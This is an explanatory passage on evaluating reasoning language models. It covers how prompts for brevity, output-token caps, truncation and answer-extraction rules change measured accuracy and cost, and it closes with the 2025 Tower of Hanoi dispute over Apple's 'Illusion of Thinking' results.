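The largest cost gap in the study is less informative because it mostly reflects the difference between a model that reasons and one that does not. Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU-Pro, but the researchers had not turned on extended thinking for Claude Haiku 4.5.

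Cost is also hard to predict for a single question. Chen and colleagues ran 60 competition problems six times each on three models, with the same prompt every time. On average, the run with the most reasoning tokens used 2.6 times as many as the run with the fewest. The largest ratio for any one question was 9.7 with GPT-5 Mini, 2.9 with GPT-5.2 and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash. They attribute the spread to randomness in the models' reasoning. They made the repeated runs on different days from the original one, so unannounced changes to the hosted models could also have contributed.

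A later version of the study covered more sets of questions and found reversals in about one in three of 336 comparisons, according to *The Price of Thinking* (2026). That paper also notes that the study was limited because it ran each model at only one reasoning setting and analysed cost separately from accuracy. A cheap model that often fails may be expensive per correct answer, because the buyer also pays for the failures.

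Long reasoning also makes careful testing expensive. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that the tested models typically wrote 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per question on demanding tests, including GPQA Diamond. Repeating the Wharton study's 4,950 responses at 10,000 tokens each would take about 50 million output tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's price, that would cost roughly $2,500 for one model and one prompt.

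### Prompts that ask for shorter reasoning

If a chain of thought contains many unnecessary words, a user may be able to save money by asking for fewer. In *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving*, Renze and Guven (2024) added "Be concise" to a step-by-step prompt and shortened the worked example in it. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten exams and other tests.

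Responses became about 49 per cent shorter, and overall accuracy did not change significantly for either model. But on the two mathematics exams, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 27.69 per cent. GPT-4 had no significant loss in any subject, although it got so many questions right that a small loss would have been hard to detect.

The instruction to be concise reduced the cost by a smaller percentage than it reduced the length of the responses. For GPT-4, the cost of 1,000 questions fell by 23 per cent, from 26.90 dollars to 20.58. The saving was smaller because the prompts, which included the worked example, accounted for more than half of the original cost, and the instruction hardly changed their length.

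In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) went further and asked for steps of at most five words each. In one of their examples, Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some away and has 12 left. The ordinary chain of thought takes five numbered steps to set up the subtraction and a sixth to do it. The draft is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8".

The researchers tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the mean number of output tokens in brackets.

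| Model | Worked examples in the prompt | Direct | Full steps | Short drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 53.3 (1) | 95.4 (205) | 91.1 (44) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 64.6 (1) | 95.8 (190) | 91.4 (40) |
| GPT-4o | No | 56.9 (2) | 94.8 (278) | 84.4 (76) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 61.9 (5) | 90.4 (249) | 65.5 (74) |

With worked examples, drafts used almost 80 per cent fewer output tokens and cut GPT-4o's response time from 4.2 seconds to 1.0. Accuracy fell by about four points, which means that both models made roughly twice as many mistakes. The drafts still did far better than the bare equations that LaMDA wrote in 2022, which gave no gain on GSM8K.

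Without examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost all the benefit of written reasoning when it wrote drafts instead of full steps. Xu and colleagues suspect that models see few such drafts in training and need examples to write useful ones. Models with fewer than about three billion parameters also lost a lot of accuracy, even with examples. Zoom's own small model scored 77.7 per cent with full steps and 50.9 per cent with drafts.

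On easier tasks, drafts reduced accuracy little or not at all. Both large models solved every coin-flip puzzle with either method. On questions about whether a sentence about sport is plausible, drafts raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 93.2 to 97.3 per cent and shortened its responses from 189 tokens to 14.

### Length against style

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, compared 31 prompts for chat models on three sets of mathematics problems. The prompts included requests to write without grammar, use only numbers or answer in Chinese. Some results on 500 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro follow, again with mean tokens in brackets.

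| Instruction | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only give the final answer | 41.8 (9) | 48.2 (7) | 42.6 (20) |
| Think step by step | 80.8 (585) | 80.8 (324) | 74.4 (551) |
| Be concise | 80.4 (415) | 78.2 (227) | 76.6 (442) |
| Only use numbers or equations | 79.4 (221) | 76.6 (130) | 63.4 (304) |
| Do not use proper grammar | 78.8 (189) | 76.8 (172) | 68.4 (217) |
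| Abbreviate words as much as possible | 74.2 (275) | 77.2 (220) | 70.2 (327) |

When instructed to drop grammar, GPT-4o used two thirds fewer tokens and scored two points lower, which is within the margin of error for 500 questions. Llama scored six points lower with the same instruction. Abbreviating words saved fewer tokens than dropping grammar, probably because a common word is often a single token while an unusual abbreviation splits into several.

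When Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy against length, most of the prompts lay close to one curve for each model and test. They concluded that the length of the reasoning affects accuracy much more than its style does. To explain the curve, they proposed that each question has a "token complexity", a minimum length that a given model needs to solve it. If t is the length of a response to question i and τᵢ is the question's token complexity, then

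the answer is right if t ≥ τᵢ, and wrong if t < τᵢ

On one question, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed about 53 tokens to answer correctly. For all but two prompts, responses longer than this were right and shorter ones were wrong. Across models and tests, a length threshold of this kind correctly predicted 90 to 97 per cent of results.

That figure somewhat overstates how well the rule works. The researchers chose each question's threshold to fit the same 31 responses they then used to check it. A question that a model always gets right, or always gets wrong, also fits the rule perfectly without showing any effect of length. They say the rule holds only for reasonable chains of thought, not for blank filler, and they tested it only on mathematics.

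If the rule is roughly right, a model could use far fewer tokens by varying the length of its answer for each question. Lee and colleagues calculate that GPT-4o would need an average of 121 tokens on the MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 415 when told to be concise. Reaching that average would require each question's threshold in advance, which no prompt can provide. A prompt asking GPT-4o to first estimate the number of tokens needed did slightly worse than one telling it to ignore grammar.

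A method that asked for a direct answer first, and for written steps only if that answer was wrong, worked better. It came close to the theoretical best, but it needs a perfect way to check answers. Such a check may be available when a program can test the result, but not for most questions people ask.

Asking for brevity works less well on models trained to reason at length. When Srivastava and colleagues told Phi-4-reasoning to answer in as few tokens as possible and without explanation, its responses shrank from 6,066 tokens to 2,235 and its score fell from 72.2 to 68.3 per cent. It still wrote almost six times as much as Phi-4 did with an ordinary prompt.

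### Length limits stated in the prompt

Some of these prompts set a numerical limit, such as "use at most 50 words". Lee and colleagues found that models did not follow these limits exactly, although stricter limits generally produced shorter responses. Models also wrote more on harder questions under the same limit.

Verma measured how closely two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models kept to a limit of 256, 512 or 1,024 reasoning tokens when solving GSM8K problems. The prompt stated the limit, and Verma repeated each test five times.

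| Model | Tokens requested | Mean tokens used | Difference from request (%) | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | +69 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | +30 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | −28 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | +55 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | −6 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | −45 | 96.7 |

Qwen3-8B exceeded the tightest limit on 82.5 per cent of the problems. It usually stopped well short of the loosest limit, which is reasonable if the number is a maximum. Accuracy hardly changed, and the small differences were within the variation between runs.

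Verma concludes that stating a token limit in the prompt neither raised accuracy nor reliably reduced cost. The conclusion about cost is too pessimistic if the aim is only to lower the average bill. Qwen3-8B used 41 per cent fewer reasoning tokens when asked for 256 than when asked for 1,024, with no loss of accuracy. However, the request did not guarantee the length of any single response, and the two models tested came from one family and were given only school-level problems.

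Verma recommends setting any firm limit on length in the software that runs the model. An output cap does this, but it can cut off the answer along with the reasoning. The software can instead end the reasoning at a set length and have the model answer from what it has written so far.

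## What output limits do to a maths score

An output cap sets a maximum cost for each response, but it can also determine the score. Verma ran one model on one maths test under seven caps, changing nothing else, and got scores from almost zero to 93 per cent.

### One model under seven caps

Qwen3-8B, in its non-thinking mode, answered all 1,319 GSM8K problems at a temperature of zero. The marking rule stayed the same throughout.

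| Output cap (tokens) | Right (%) | Truncation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 100.0 |
| 16 | 1.36 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.27 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 4.85 | 99.1 |
| 256 | 51.55 | 59.2 |
| 512 | 92.04 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 93.18 | 0.2 |

The score of 0.08 per cent at the lowest cap represents one problem solved, and nobody would mistake it for the model's real ability. The 52 per cent at 256 tokens is more likely to mislead, because it is a believable score for a mediocre model. An evaluator who did not check the truncation rate would have no reason to suspect that most of the responses were cut off.

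Most of the rise comes between 128 and 512 tokens because most responses end in that range. With room to finish, the model averaged about 290 tokens per problem.

With a 256-token limit, only 40.8 per cent of the responses finished, yet 51.55 per cent were correct. Even if every finished response was correct, more than a tenth of the problems must have been answered correctly in truncated responses. Verma inspected another set of this model's responses and found that some gave the answer and then kept writing. A formula that counts every truncated response as wrong would therefore give too low a score here.

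Verma also compared the answers problem by problem. On a sample of 512 problems, raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. On the full test, raising it again to 4,096 changed only seven final answers, one of which went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right.

Raising the cap lengthened the average response only slightly, from 290.4 tokens to 293.3, about as much as one or two responses would add by running on to the new cap.

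### Three marking rules for the same text

Verma measured the effect of answer extraction by marking the same set of Qwen3-8B responses, each capped at 512 tokens, with three rules.

| Rule for finding the answer | Marked right (of 1,319) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37 |
| Number after "####", the answer marker used in GSM8K | 1,159 | 87.87 |
| Number after a phrase such as "answer is" or in a closing equation; otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59 |

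The highest and lowest scores are 35.78 points apart, although the rules scored identical text. The last-number rule found 33 more correct answers than the marker rule, partly because some responses gave their final value somewhere other than the marker. The third rule did badly because its patterns also matched intermediate calculations. Reading a few of the responses it marked wrong would have revealed this.

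Verma's results also contain an unexplained difference. With the same model, test and cap, the marker rule gave 87.87 per cent here but 92.04 per cent in the cap sweep, a difference of 55 problems. When Verma reran the model with identical software, fewer than one response in a hundred changed, so random variation explains little of the difference. The prompt or the exact rule probably differed between the two runs.

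In a separate run, Verma turned on thinking mode with a cap of 256 tokens. The model used all 256 on reasoning and never began its answer. It still scored 8.4 per cent, so the marking program must have taken the correct answers from the unfinished reasoning.

### Thinking and non-thinking modes under the same cap

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, gave Qwen3-8B the same 1,319 problems in thinking and non-thinking modes, with the same caps on output tokens. In thinking mode, the cap covered both the reasoning and the answer. In non-thinking mode, the model still wrote about 150 tokens of working per problem, so the test compares long reasoning with short working rather than with no working.

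| Mode | Output cap | Right (%) | Finished (%) | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | 256 | 87.5 | 88.8 | 146 |
| Non-thinking | 512 | 93.1 | 99.7 | 152 |
| Thinking | 256 | 18.0 | 1.4 | 255 |
| Thinking | 512 | 56.9 | 37.4 | 460 |
| Thinking | 2,048 | 93.1 | About 93 | 744 |

With a 512-token limit, thinking mode scored 36.2 points lower. Its reasoning was sound when it had room to finish, with 99.0 per cent of finished responses right, against 31.8 per cent of truncated ones. The scores were not equal until the limit reached 2,048 tokens, where thinking mode used almost five times as many tokens. Longer reasoning brought no gain in accuracy on problems this easy, as with Phi-4 and its reasoning version on simple arithmetic.

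Nie and colleagues found that the cap had a similar effect on a model from another family, a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Its GSM8K score rose from 19.9 per cent with a 256-token cap to 59.6 at 512 and 63.8 at 1,024. This model has no non-thinking mode, so they could not test whether shorter working would have raised the score.

They also tested larger models, with these results at a cap of 512 tokens:

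| Model | Non-thinking (%) | Thinking (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93.1 | 56.9 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-32B (120 problems only) | 98.3 | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.2 | 15.5 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.5 | 18.4 | 77.1 |

Nie and colleagues conclude that the loss grows with model size because larger models write longer chains of thought. The chains did get longer, from a median of 540 tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model to 993 for the 9-billion one, and only 0.7 per cent of the 27-billion model's responses finished within 512 tokens.

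But model size does not explain these results well. The gap more than doubled between 8 and 9 billion parameters, then stayed the same up to 27 billion. Qwen3-32B is four times the size of Qwen3-8B but had almost the same gap. The two models with the large gaps belong to a newer generation, Qwen3.5, which seems to reason at greater length regardless of model size.

An output limit that suits one model can greatly lower its successor's score. Even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 87.5 per cent in thinking mode and 98.0 per cent in non-thinking mode.

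### Harder tasks and the crossover

The crossover is the output limit at which thinking mode first scores as well as non-thinking mode. To see how it varies, Nie and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on 1,187 questions from five tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles.

| Test | Output cap | Non-thinking (%) | Thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
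| BIG-Bench Hard | 256 | 49.9 | 16.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 512 | 66.4 | 45.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1,024 | 75.1 | 73.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,048 | 75.1 | 86.0 |
| MATH-500 | 2,048 | 68.4 | 54.8 |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | 68.6 | 71.0 |

On MATH-500, the crossover comes between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, later than on GSM8K. On the puzzles, it comes between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, no later than on GSM8K, although the model's non-thinking score was much lower on the puzzles. The crossover depends on how long the chains are and how well the model does without them, and difficulty affects both.

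Results also varied among the five kinds of puzzle. In one task, the model must work out which of three objects each person holds after a series of swaps. At 256 tokens, thinking mode scored 0.8 per cent on this task and non-thinking mode scored 88.8 per cent. At 2,048 tokens, thinking mode led by 99.2 to 94.8. On questions about dates, thinking mode led by 16 points at 1,024 tokens and by about 30 at 2,048. On questions about cause and effect, it trailed by almost four points even at the highest cap.

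A test of these puzzles with a 512-token output limit would have suggested that thinking mode harms reasoning, but with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the same mode raised the average score by 11 points.

### Combining finished and truncated responses in one formula

The score of a capped run is a mixture of two groups of responses. Let F be the share of responses that finish, a the accuracy of the finished ones and t the accuracy of the truncated ones. Out of N questions, F × N responses finish, and a share a of those are right. The other (1 − F) × N hit the cap, and a share t of those are right. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives

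accuracy = F × a + (1 − F) × t

For thinking mode at 512 tokens, F is 0.374, a is 99.0 per cent and t is 31.8 per cent:

0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 37.0 + 19.9 = 56.9 per cent

This necessarily matches the measured score, because all three values come from the same run. The formula is useful because it separates the two contributions. About a third of the score came from truncated responses. Some of these may have finished just under the cap, because Nie and colleagues counted a response as finished only if it used less than 95 per cent of the cap.

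The formula also gives the share of chains that must finish for thinking mode to match the 93.1 per cent of non-thinking mode. Setting the accuracy to 93.1 and solving for F gives

F = (93.1 − t) / (a − t) = (93.1 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8) = 61.3 / 67.2 ≈ 0.91

For the two modes to tie, about 91 per cent of the chains have to finish within the cap. At 2,048 tokens, 92.8 per cent finished and the modes tied. An evaluator can estimate the crossover without testing every cap by measuring the chains on a small sample of questions and finding the length that 91 per cent of them stay under. In 20 trials, Nie and colleagues used random samples of 50 GSM8K problems to predict thinking-mode scores at several caps, with a typical error of about 3.5 points.

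The estimate is approximate because a and t change with the cap. Short chains tend to come from easy questions, so raising the cap lets chains on harder questions finish, and a tends to fall. The responses still truncated are also on harder questions, but they contain more reasoning, so the marking program is more likely to find a correct answer in them.

On GSM8K, a was 100 per cent and t was 16.8 per cent at a cap of 256 tokens. Combining those values with the share of responses that finished at 512 tokens predicts a score of 47.9 per cent, which is nine points too low.

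The error was larger on MATH-500. When the cap rose from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, accuracy on finished responses (a) fell from 100 to 78.7 per cent, and accuracy on truncated responses (t) rose from 17.8 to 36.5 per cent. Using the values of a and t from the lower cap would predict a score of 32.4 per cent at the higher cap, but the model scored 44.0. The 100 per cent figure was unreliable because only one of the 500 responses had finished at the lower cap.

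For the same reason, an evaluator cannot correct a capped test by excluding the truncated responses. At 512 tokens, thinking mode would then score 99.0 per cent, but the remaining problems would be mostly easy ones. It scored 93.1 per cent when nearly all of its responses could finish.

### Two scores for one model at 256 tokens

Verma tested Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode on all of GSM8K, with a cap of 256 tokens and a temperature of zero, and measured a score of 51.55 per cent. Nie and colleagues tested the same model on all of GSM8K with the same mode, cap and temperature, and measured 87.5 per cent.

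Response length explains most of the difference. With room to finish, the model wrote about 290 tokens per problem in Verma's runs and about 150 in Nie and colleagues' runs. A 256-token cap therefore truncated 59.2 per cent of Verma's responses but only 11.2 per cent of Nie and colleagues'. When Nie and colleagues halved their cap to 128 tokens, their score fell to 50.8 per cent, close to Verma's at 256. With a large enough cap, the model scored about 93 per cent in both studies.

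Answer extraction matters much less here. Verma's rule needed a marker before the answer, while the program Nie and colleagues used could fall back on the last number in the text, so it could still mark a truncated response right. But 1,106 of their 1,319 responses were both finished and right, so the model would have scored 83.9 per cent even if every truncated response had counted as wrong.

Nie and colleagues overstate how much their fallback favoured thinking mode. Their evidence is that, without it, thinking mode at 512 tokens would have scored below 6 per cent. Truncation cannot explain so large a fall, because 37.4 per cent of the responses had finished and almost all of those were right. Most finished responses lacked an explicit "final answer" marker, which only 6.1 per cent of all the thinking responses contained. In non-thinking mode at 256 tokens, only 0.6 per cent contained one,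 so both modes depended on the fallback.

The two studies do not show why the responses in Verma's runs were twice as long. Different prompts are the most likely cause, since Lee and colleagues found that wording alone could change response length several-fold. The two studies also used different software to run the model. Verma's book does not include the raw prompts and outputs, so outsiders cannot compare them with the other study's.

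Other settings can also change response length. When Nie and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.7 on 200 problems, the average non-thinking response grew from 140 to 216 tokens. Under the 256-token cap, the score fell from 89 to 62 per cent.

Scores can still differ when the output limit and the mode are the same. On MATH-500 with a 2,048-token limit, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode scored 54.8 per cent on one type of graphics processor and 44.0 per cent on another. Nie and colleagues attribute variation of about five points to differences in how processors round numbers, which would explain only about half of this gap.

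### Separate limits for reasoning and answer

Nie and colleagues use the term "coupling tax" for what a model loses when its reasoning and its answer share one limit. The software can avoid this by limiting the reasoning and then requesting the answer separately, much as Kojima and colleagues did with their second prompt in 2022. On MATH-500, the method that Nie and colleagues tested has three steps:

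1. The model tries the problem in non-thinking mode with a cap of 512 tokens. If it finishes, that answer counts.
2. If it does not finish, it starts again in thinking mode with a limit of up to 4,096 tokens. If it finishes this time, the new answer counts.
3. If the reasoning reaches its limit, the software gives the unfinished text back to the model in non-thinking mode, with another 256 tokens in which to answer.

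For comparison, they ran the first two steps without the third, so that the reasoning and the answer had to share the limit.

| Method on MATH-500 | Right (%) | Mean output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking mode, cap of 4,096 | 68.6 | 684 |
| Thinking mode, cap of 4,096 | 71.0 | 2,567 |
| Steps 1 and 2 only | 71.8 | 2,565 |
| All three steps | 74.0 | 2,401 |
| All three steps, with 512 tokens for the answer and a second try if the program finds no clear answer | 78.8 | 2,645 |
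| Majority vote over five non-thinking responses, cap of 1,024 | 76.6 | 2,685 |

The clearest evidence for the third step comes from an earlier trial on 106 problems that the model had not finished in step 1. It did not finish any of them in step 2 either, with a reasoning limit of 1,024 tokens. Taking whatever answer the program could find in the unfinished reasoning got 10.4 per cent of the problems right, while asking the model to answer from the same reasoning got 35.8 per cent right. The unfinished reasoning often contained enough to reach a correct answer, even though the model had not yet stated one.

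The third step helps less as the reasoning limit rises, because more of the reasoning finishes within it. The step added 12.2 points with a limit of 2,048 tokens and 2.2 points with 4,096. At 2,048, all three steps together scored 67.2 per cent with 1,573 output tokens. Plain non-thinking mode scored slightly higher, at 68.4 per cent, with only 585 tokens.

On GSM8K, the three steps with smaller limits scored 91.4 per cent and used an average of 204 tokens. Raising the non-thinking limit to 512 tokens gave 93.1 per cent with an average of 152. Separate limits are therefore useful only on problems where thinking mode can improve the result.

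The output token counts in the table also exclude the input tokens from step 3, when the model has to process its unfinished reasoning again. For the version that scored 78.8 per cent, these added an average of 1,286 tokens per problem, for a total of 3,931. This version used almost six times the tokens that non-thinking mode generated, and it scored ten points higher. Input tokens usually cost less than output tokens, but the extra request also takes time.

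The vote over five short responses came within about two points of this version, a difference that was not statistically significant. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone, scoring 83.6 per cent with 3,499 output tokens, or 4,122 including the reasoning that the model read again. The program used the short responses' answer if at least three of the five agreed, and otherwise used the answer from the three-step method. Google's CoT@32 also had a fallback for low agreement, but it used a direct answer instead of longer reasoning.

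Someone who uses a commercial model with hidden reasoning usually cannot do any of this, because step 3 requires the text of the reasoning.

### When partial reasoning did worse than none

In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) found several cases in which a model did much worse with unfinished reasoning than with none, even though unfinished reasoning might contain most of a solution. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They measured how many tokens each model normally used with each kind of prompt, then limited it to 10, 30, 50 or 70 per cent of that number.

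With its output limited to 50 per cent of normal length, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17 per cent of the problems with a chain of thought and 53 per cent when told to give only the answer. At a 30 per cent limit, it solved 7 per cent with a chain of thought and 47 per cent without one. Gemini 3 Flash, limited to 10 per cent of its normal length, solved 17 per cent with a chain of thought and 67 per cent without one. These percentages are consistent with a set of 30 problems, the number in one year's two AIME papers, in which case DeepSeek would have solved 5 problems with a chain of thought and 16 without one at the 50 per cent limit.

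Su and colleagues suggest that an incomplete chain of thought misleads the model. For example, the model may have introduced a quantity without working out its value, and then have to guess. But a response that stops before giving an answer also scores zero, and their results do not separate the two explanations. When limited to 10 per cent of their normal output length, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved no problems with a chain of thought, a result that truncation alone would produce.

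The comparison is also weak because the two scores at "50 per cent" do not come from equal token limits. Each limit was a share of what the model normally used with that prompt, so half of a long chain of thought may be thousands of tokens and half of a direct answer only a few. Su and colleagues give success rates but no token counts, so a reader cannot check how many tokens each response was allowed, or whether the models wrote some working when told not to.

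Token counts might also explain why Grok 4.1 did so much better than the others. It still solved 83 per cent of the problems at a tenth of its normal length. It may be able to shorten its reasoning under a limit, or the limit may not have covered its hidden reasoning.

An experiment by Nie and colleagues comes closer to testing whether partial reasoning misleads a model, because it reserves tokens for the answer. They let Qwen3-8B reason about each GSM8K problem for up to 256 tokens, then passed the text to non-thinking mode with another 256 tokens for the answer. The model scored 67.6 per cent this way. In the same experiment, it scored 87.0 per cent using non-thinking mode alone, capped at 256 tokens.

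So partial reasoning did worse than none even when truncation could not remove the answer. But the two stages together averaged 263 tokens, about 255 of them reasoning, so the model must usually have stated an answer in a few tokens without finishing the calculation. The partial reasoning may have hurt mainly by leading the model to skip the 150 or so tokens of working it would otherwise have written. Prompting it to finish the solution before answering would test this.

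In another experiment, Nie and colleagues reserved half of a 512-token cap for the answer, and the model scored 56.0 per cent, the same as without the reservation. They conclude that poor reasoning under short limits matters more than lost answers. But the two runs also had the same average length, 460 tokens, and the same share of responses that hit the cap, 62.6 per cent. Limiting the reasoning to 256 tokens should have changed at least one of these figures, so the reservation may never have taken effect.

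### Checks for an evaluator

Output limits still affect comparisons between leading models. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to reason more briefly. They report that, with a budget of roughly 2,000 tokens, it averaged 62.7 per cent over four maths tests, compared with 54.4 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The token counts suggest that the output limit was too low for the large models. On the AIME problems, Kimi K2 and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model both averaged exactly 2,048 tokens and scored zero. Such a round average almost certainly means that every response hit a 2,048-token cap. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 2,020 tokens and scored 10 per cent.

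Zeng and colleagues allowed their own models up to 8,192 tokens, and one version averaged 3,276 on the same problems. The comparison therefore matched average lengths but apparently not token limits. It is reasonable evidence that the small model solves more problems in short responses, a narrower claim that Zeng and colleagues also make, but not that it is better at mathematics than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

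An evaluator can catch most of these problems with a few checks, many of which Verma recommends:

- Record why each response ended, and report the truncation rate for every model and mode. A single rate for the whole test can hide one model that hit the cap far more often than the others.
- Choose the cap on questions outside the final test. Raise it until almost no responses reach it and the score stops rising by more than a margin fixed in advance. Repeat this for each new model, prompt, task and reasoning mode.
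- Report the cap together with the median length and the length of the longest responses, and count reasoning and answer tokens separately where possible. If an average is close to the cap, most responses probably hit it.
- Give the accuracy of finished and truncated responses separately, along with the overall score.
- Save the responses and mark them with more than one extraction rule. Then read a sample of those marked right, those marked wrong and those in which the program found no answer.
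- Compare two settings question by question, because gains and losses can cancel out in the total.
- Check that the settings took effect, since some hosting companies do not apply them as requested.
- Name the software that ran the model, along with the prompt and settings. Verma cites a 2026 study in which one reasoning model's GSM8K scores differed by up to 16.6 points between five programs for running models.

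Raising the cap will not always eliminate truncation, because a model can get stuck repeating itself and never finish. If a response is still repeating itself at a very high cap, the model caused the failure, and the evaluator should count the response as wrong.

If the product being tested has a low output limit, the evaluator should test with the same limit, but should also try a mode or prompt that produces shorter answers before attributing a low score to weak maths ability.

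## The Tower of Hanoi dispute of 2025

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading reasoning models failed to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more than about eight disks. A widely shared reply argued that the answers were too long for the models' output limits. Later experiments found that these limits do not explain the first failures, at seven or eight disks. At 13 disks or more, however, a full answer would have exceeded the 64,000-token limit of most of the models.

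### Why the number of moves doubles

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of N disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

The largest disk can move to the third peg only when all the others are on the second. The player therefore moves the N − 1 smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the N − 1 smaller disks on top of it. If M(N) is the smallest number of moves for N disks, then

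M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. Five disks take 31 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take more than a million. The method stays the same and fits in a few lines of code, so adding disks makes the answer much longer without making any single move much harder to choose.

### Apple's experiment

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles because they could raise the difficulty in small steps, and because they suspected that models had seen many questions from standard mathematics tests in training. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has no trained reasoning stage. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini.

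The prompt required a complete list of moves in the final answer and whenever the model tried out a solution in its reasoning. Each move in the final answer was written as a disk number and two peg numbers. A simulator checked every move. The solution didn't have to be the shortest, but one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could generate up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

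With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at five disks. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2 per cent of its attempts at eight disks but none at nine. Every reasoning model's accuracy eventually fell to zero as disks were added. The models without trained reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles and used fewer tokens, but their accuracy reached zero with fewer disks.

Two other results surprised the researchers. The models reasoned longer as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse their reasoning became shorter, even with plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included the method for solving the puzzle, the models still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models had fundamental limits.

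### The reply about output limits

The reply was Opus and Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, dated 10 June. The first author, "C. Opus", was Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, and the second, Alex Lawsen, worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Lawsen later called the paper a joke full of errors and was surprised by how many people took it seriously.

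The most important error was in the token count. The first version assumed that a model had to write out the whole sequence again at each step, at about five tokens per move:

tokens ≈ 5 × (2ᴺ − 1)²

By this formula, eight disks would take about 325,000 tokens, and the collapse would occur near the token limit. The paper put the largest puzzle that would fit in 64,000 tokens at seven or eight disks, although its formula gives more than 80,000 tokens for seven.

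Apple's prompt asked for only one list in the final answer, so the length grows in proportion to the number of moves, not its square. The corrected version, which has a new title and names only Lawsen as author, assumes ten tokens per move:

tokens ≈ 10 × (2ᴺ − 1)

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Share of a 64,000-token limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16 |
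| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512 |

The largest puzzle that fits within the token limit is therefore 12 disks for the Claude and DeepSeek models, and 13 for o3-mini, whose limit the paper gives as 100,000 tokens. The correction raised this maximum well above the sizes at which the models had started to fail, which removed the paper's best argument about those sizes.

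These counts exclude the reasoning. If a model drafts the list once while reasoning, as Apple's prompt required, and then copies it into the answer, 11 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 12 take about 82,000. The practical maximum under a 64,000-token limit may therefore be 11 disks.

Opus and Lawsen also argued that a model may stop early to avoid giving too long an answer. They quoted a model's response from someone else's replication of the experiment: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." A marking program would count this as a failure to solve the puzzle.

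For their third argument, they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 to write a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They report very high accuracy, with responses of under 5,000 tokens, but admit that they ran too few trials for firm statistics.

### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

Opus and Lawsen were right that another of Apple's puzzles, River Crossing, included cases with no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Apple scored every response to such cases as a failure.

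Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from the revised version of their paper. They pointed out that the models had mostly failed the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in 11 moves. Opus and Lawsen had also claimed that the models scored zero for correctly recognising impossible puzzles, but they gave no examples of such responses.

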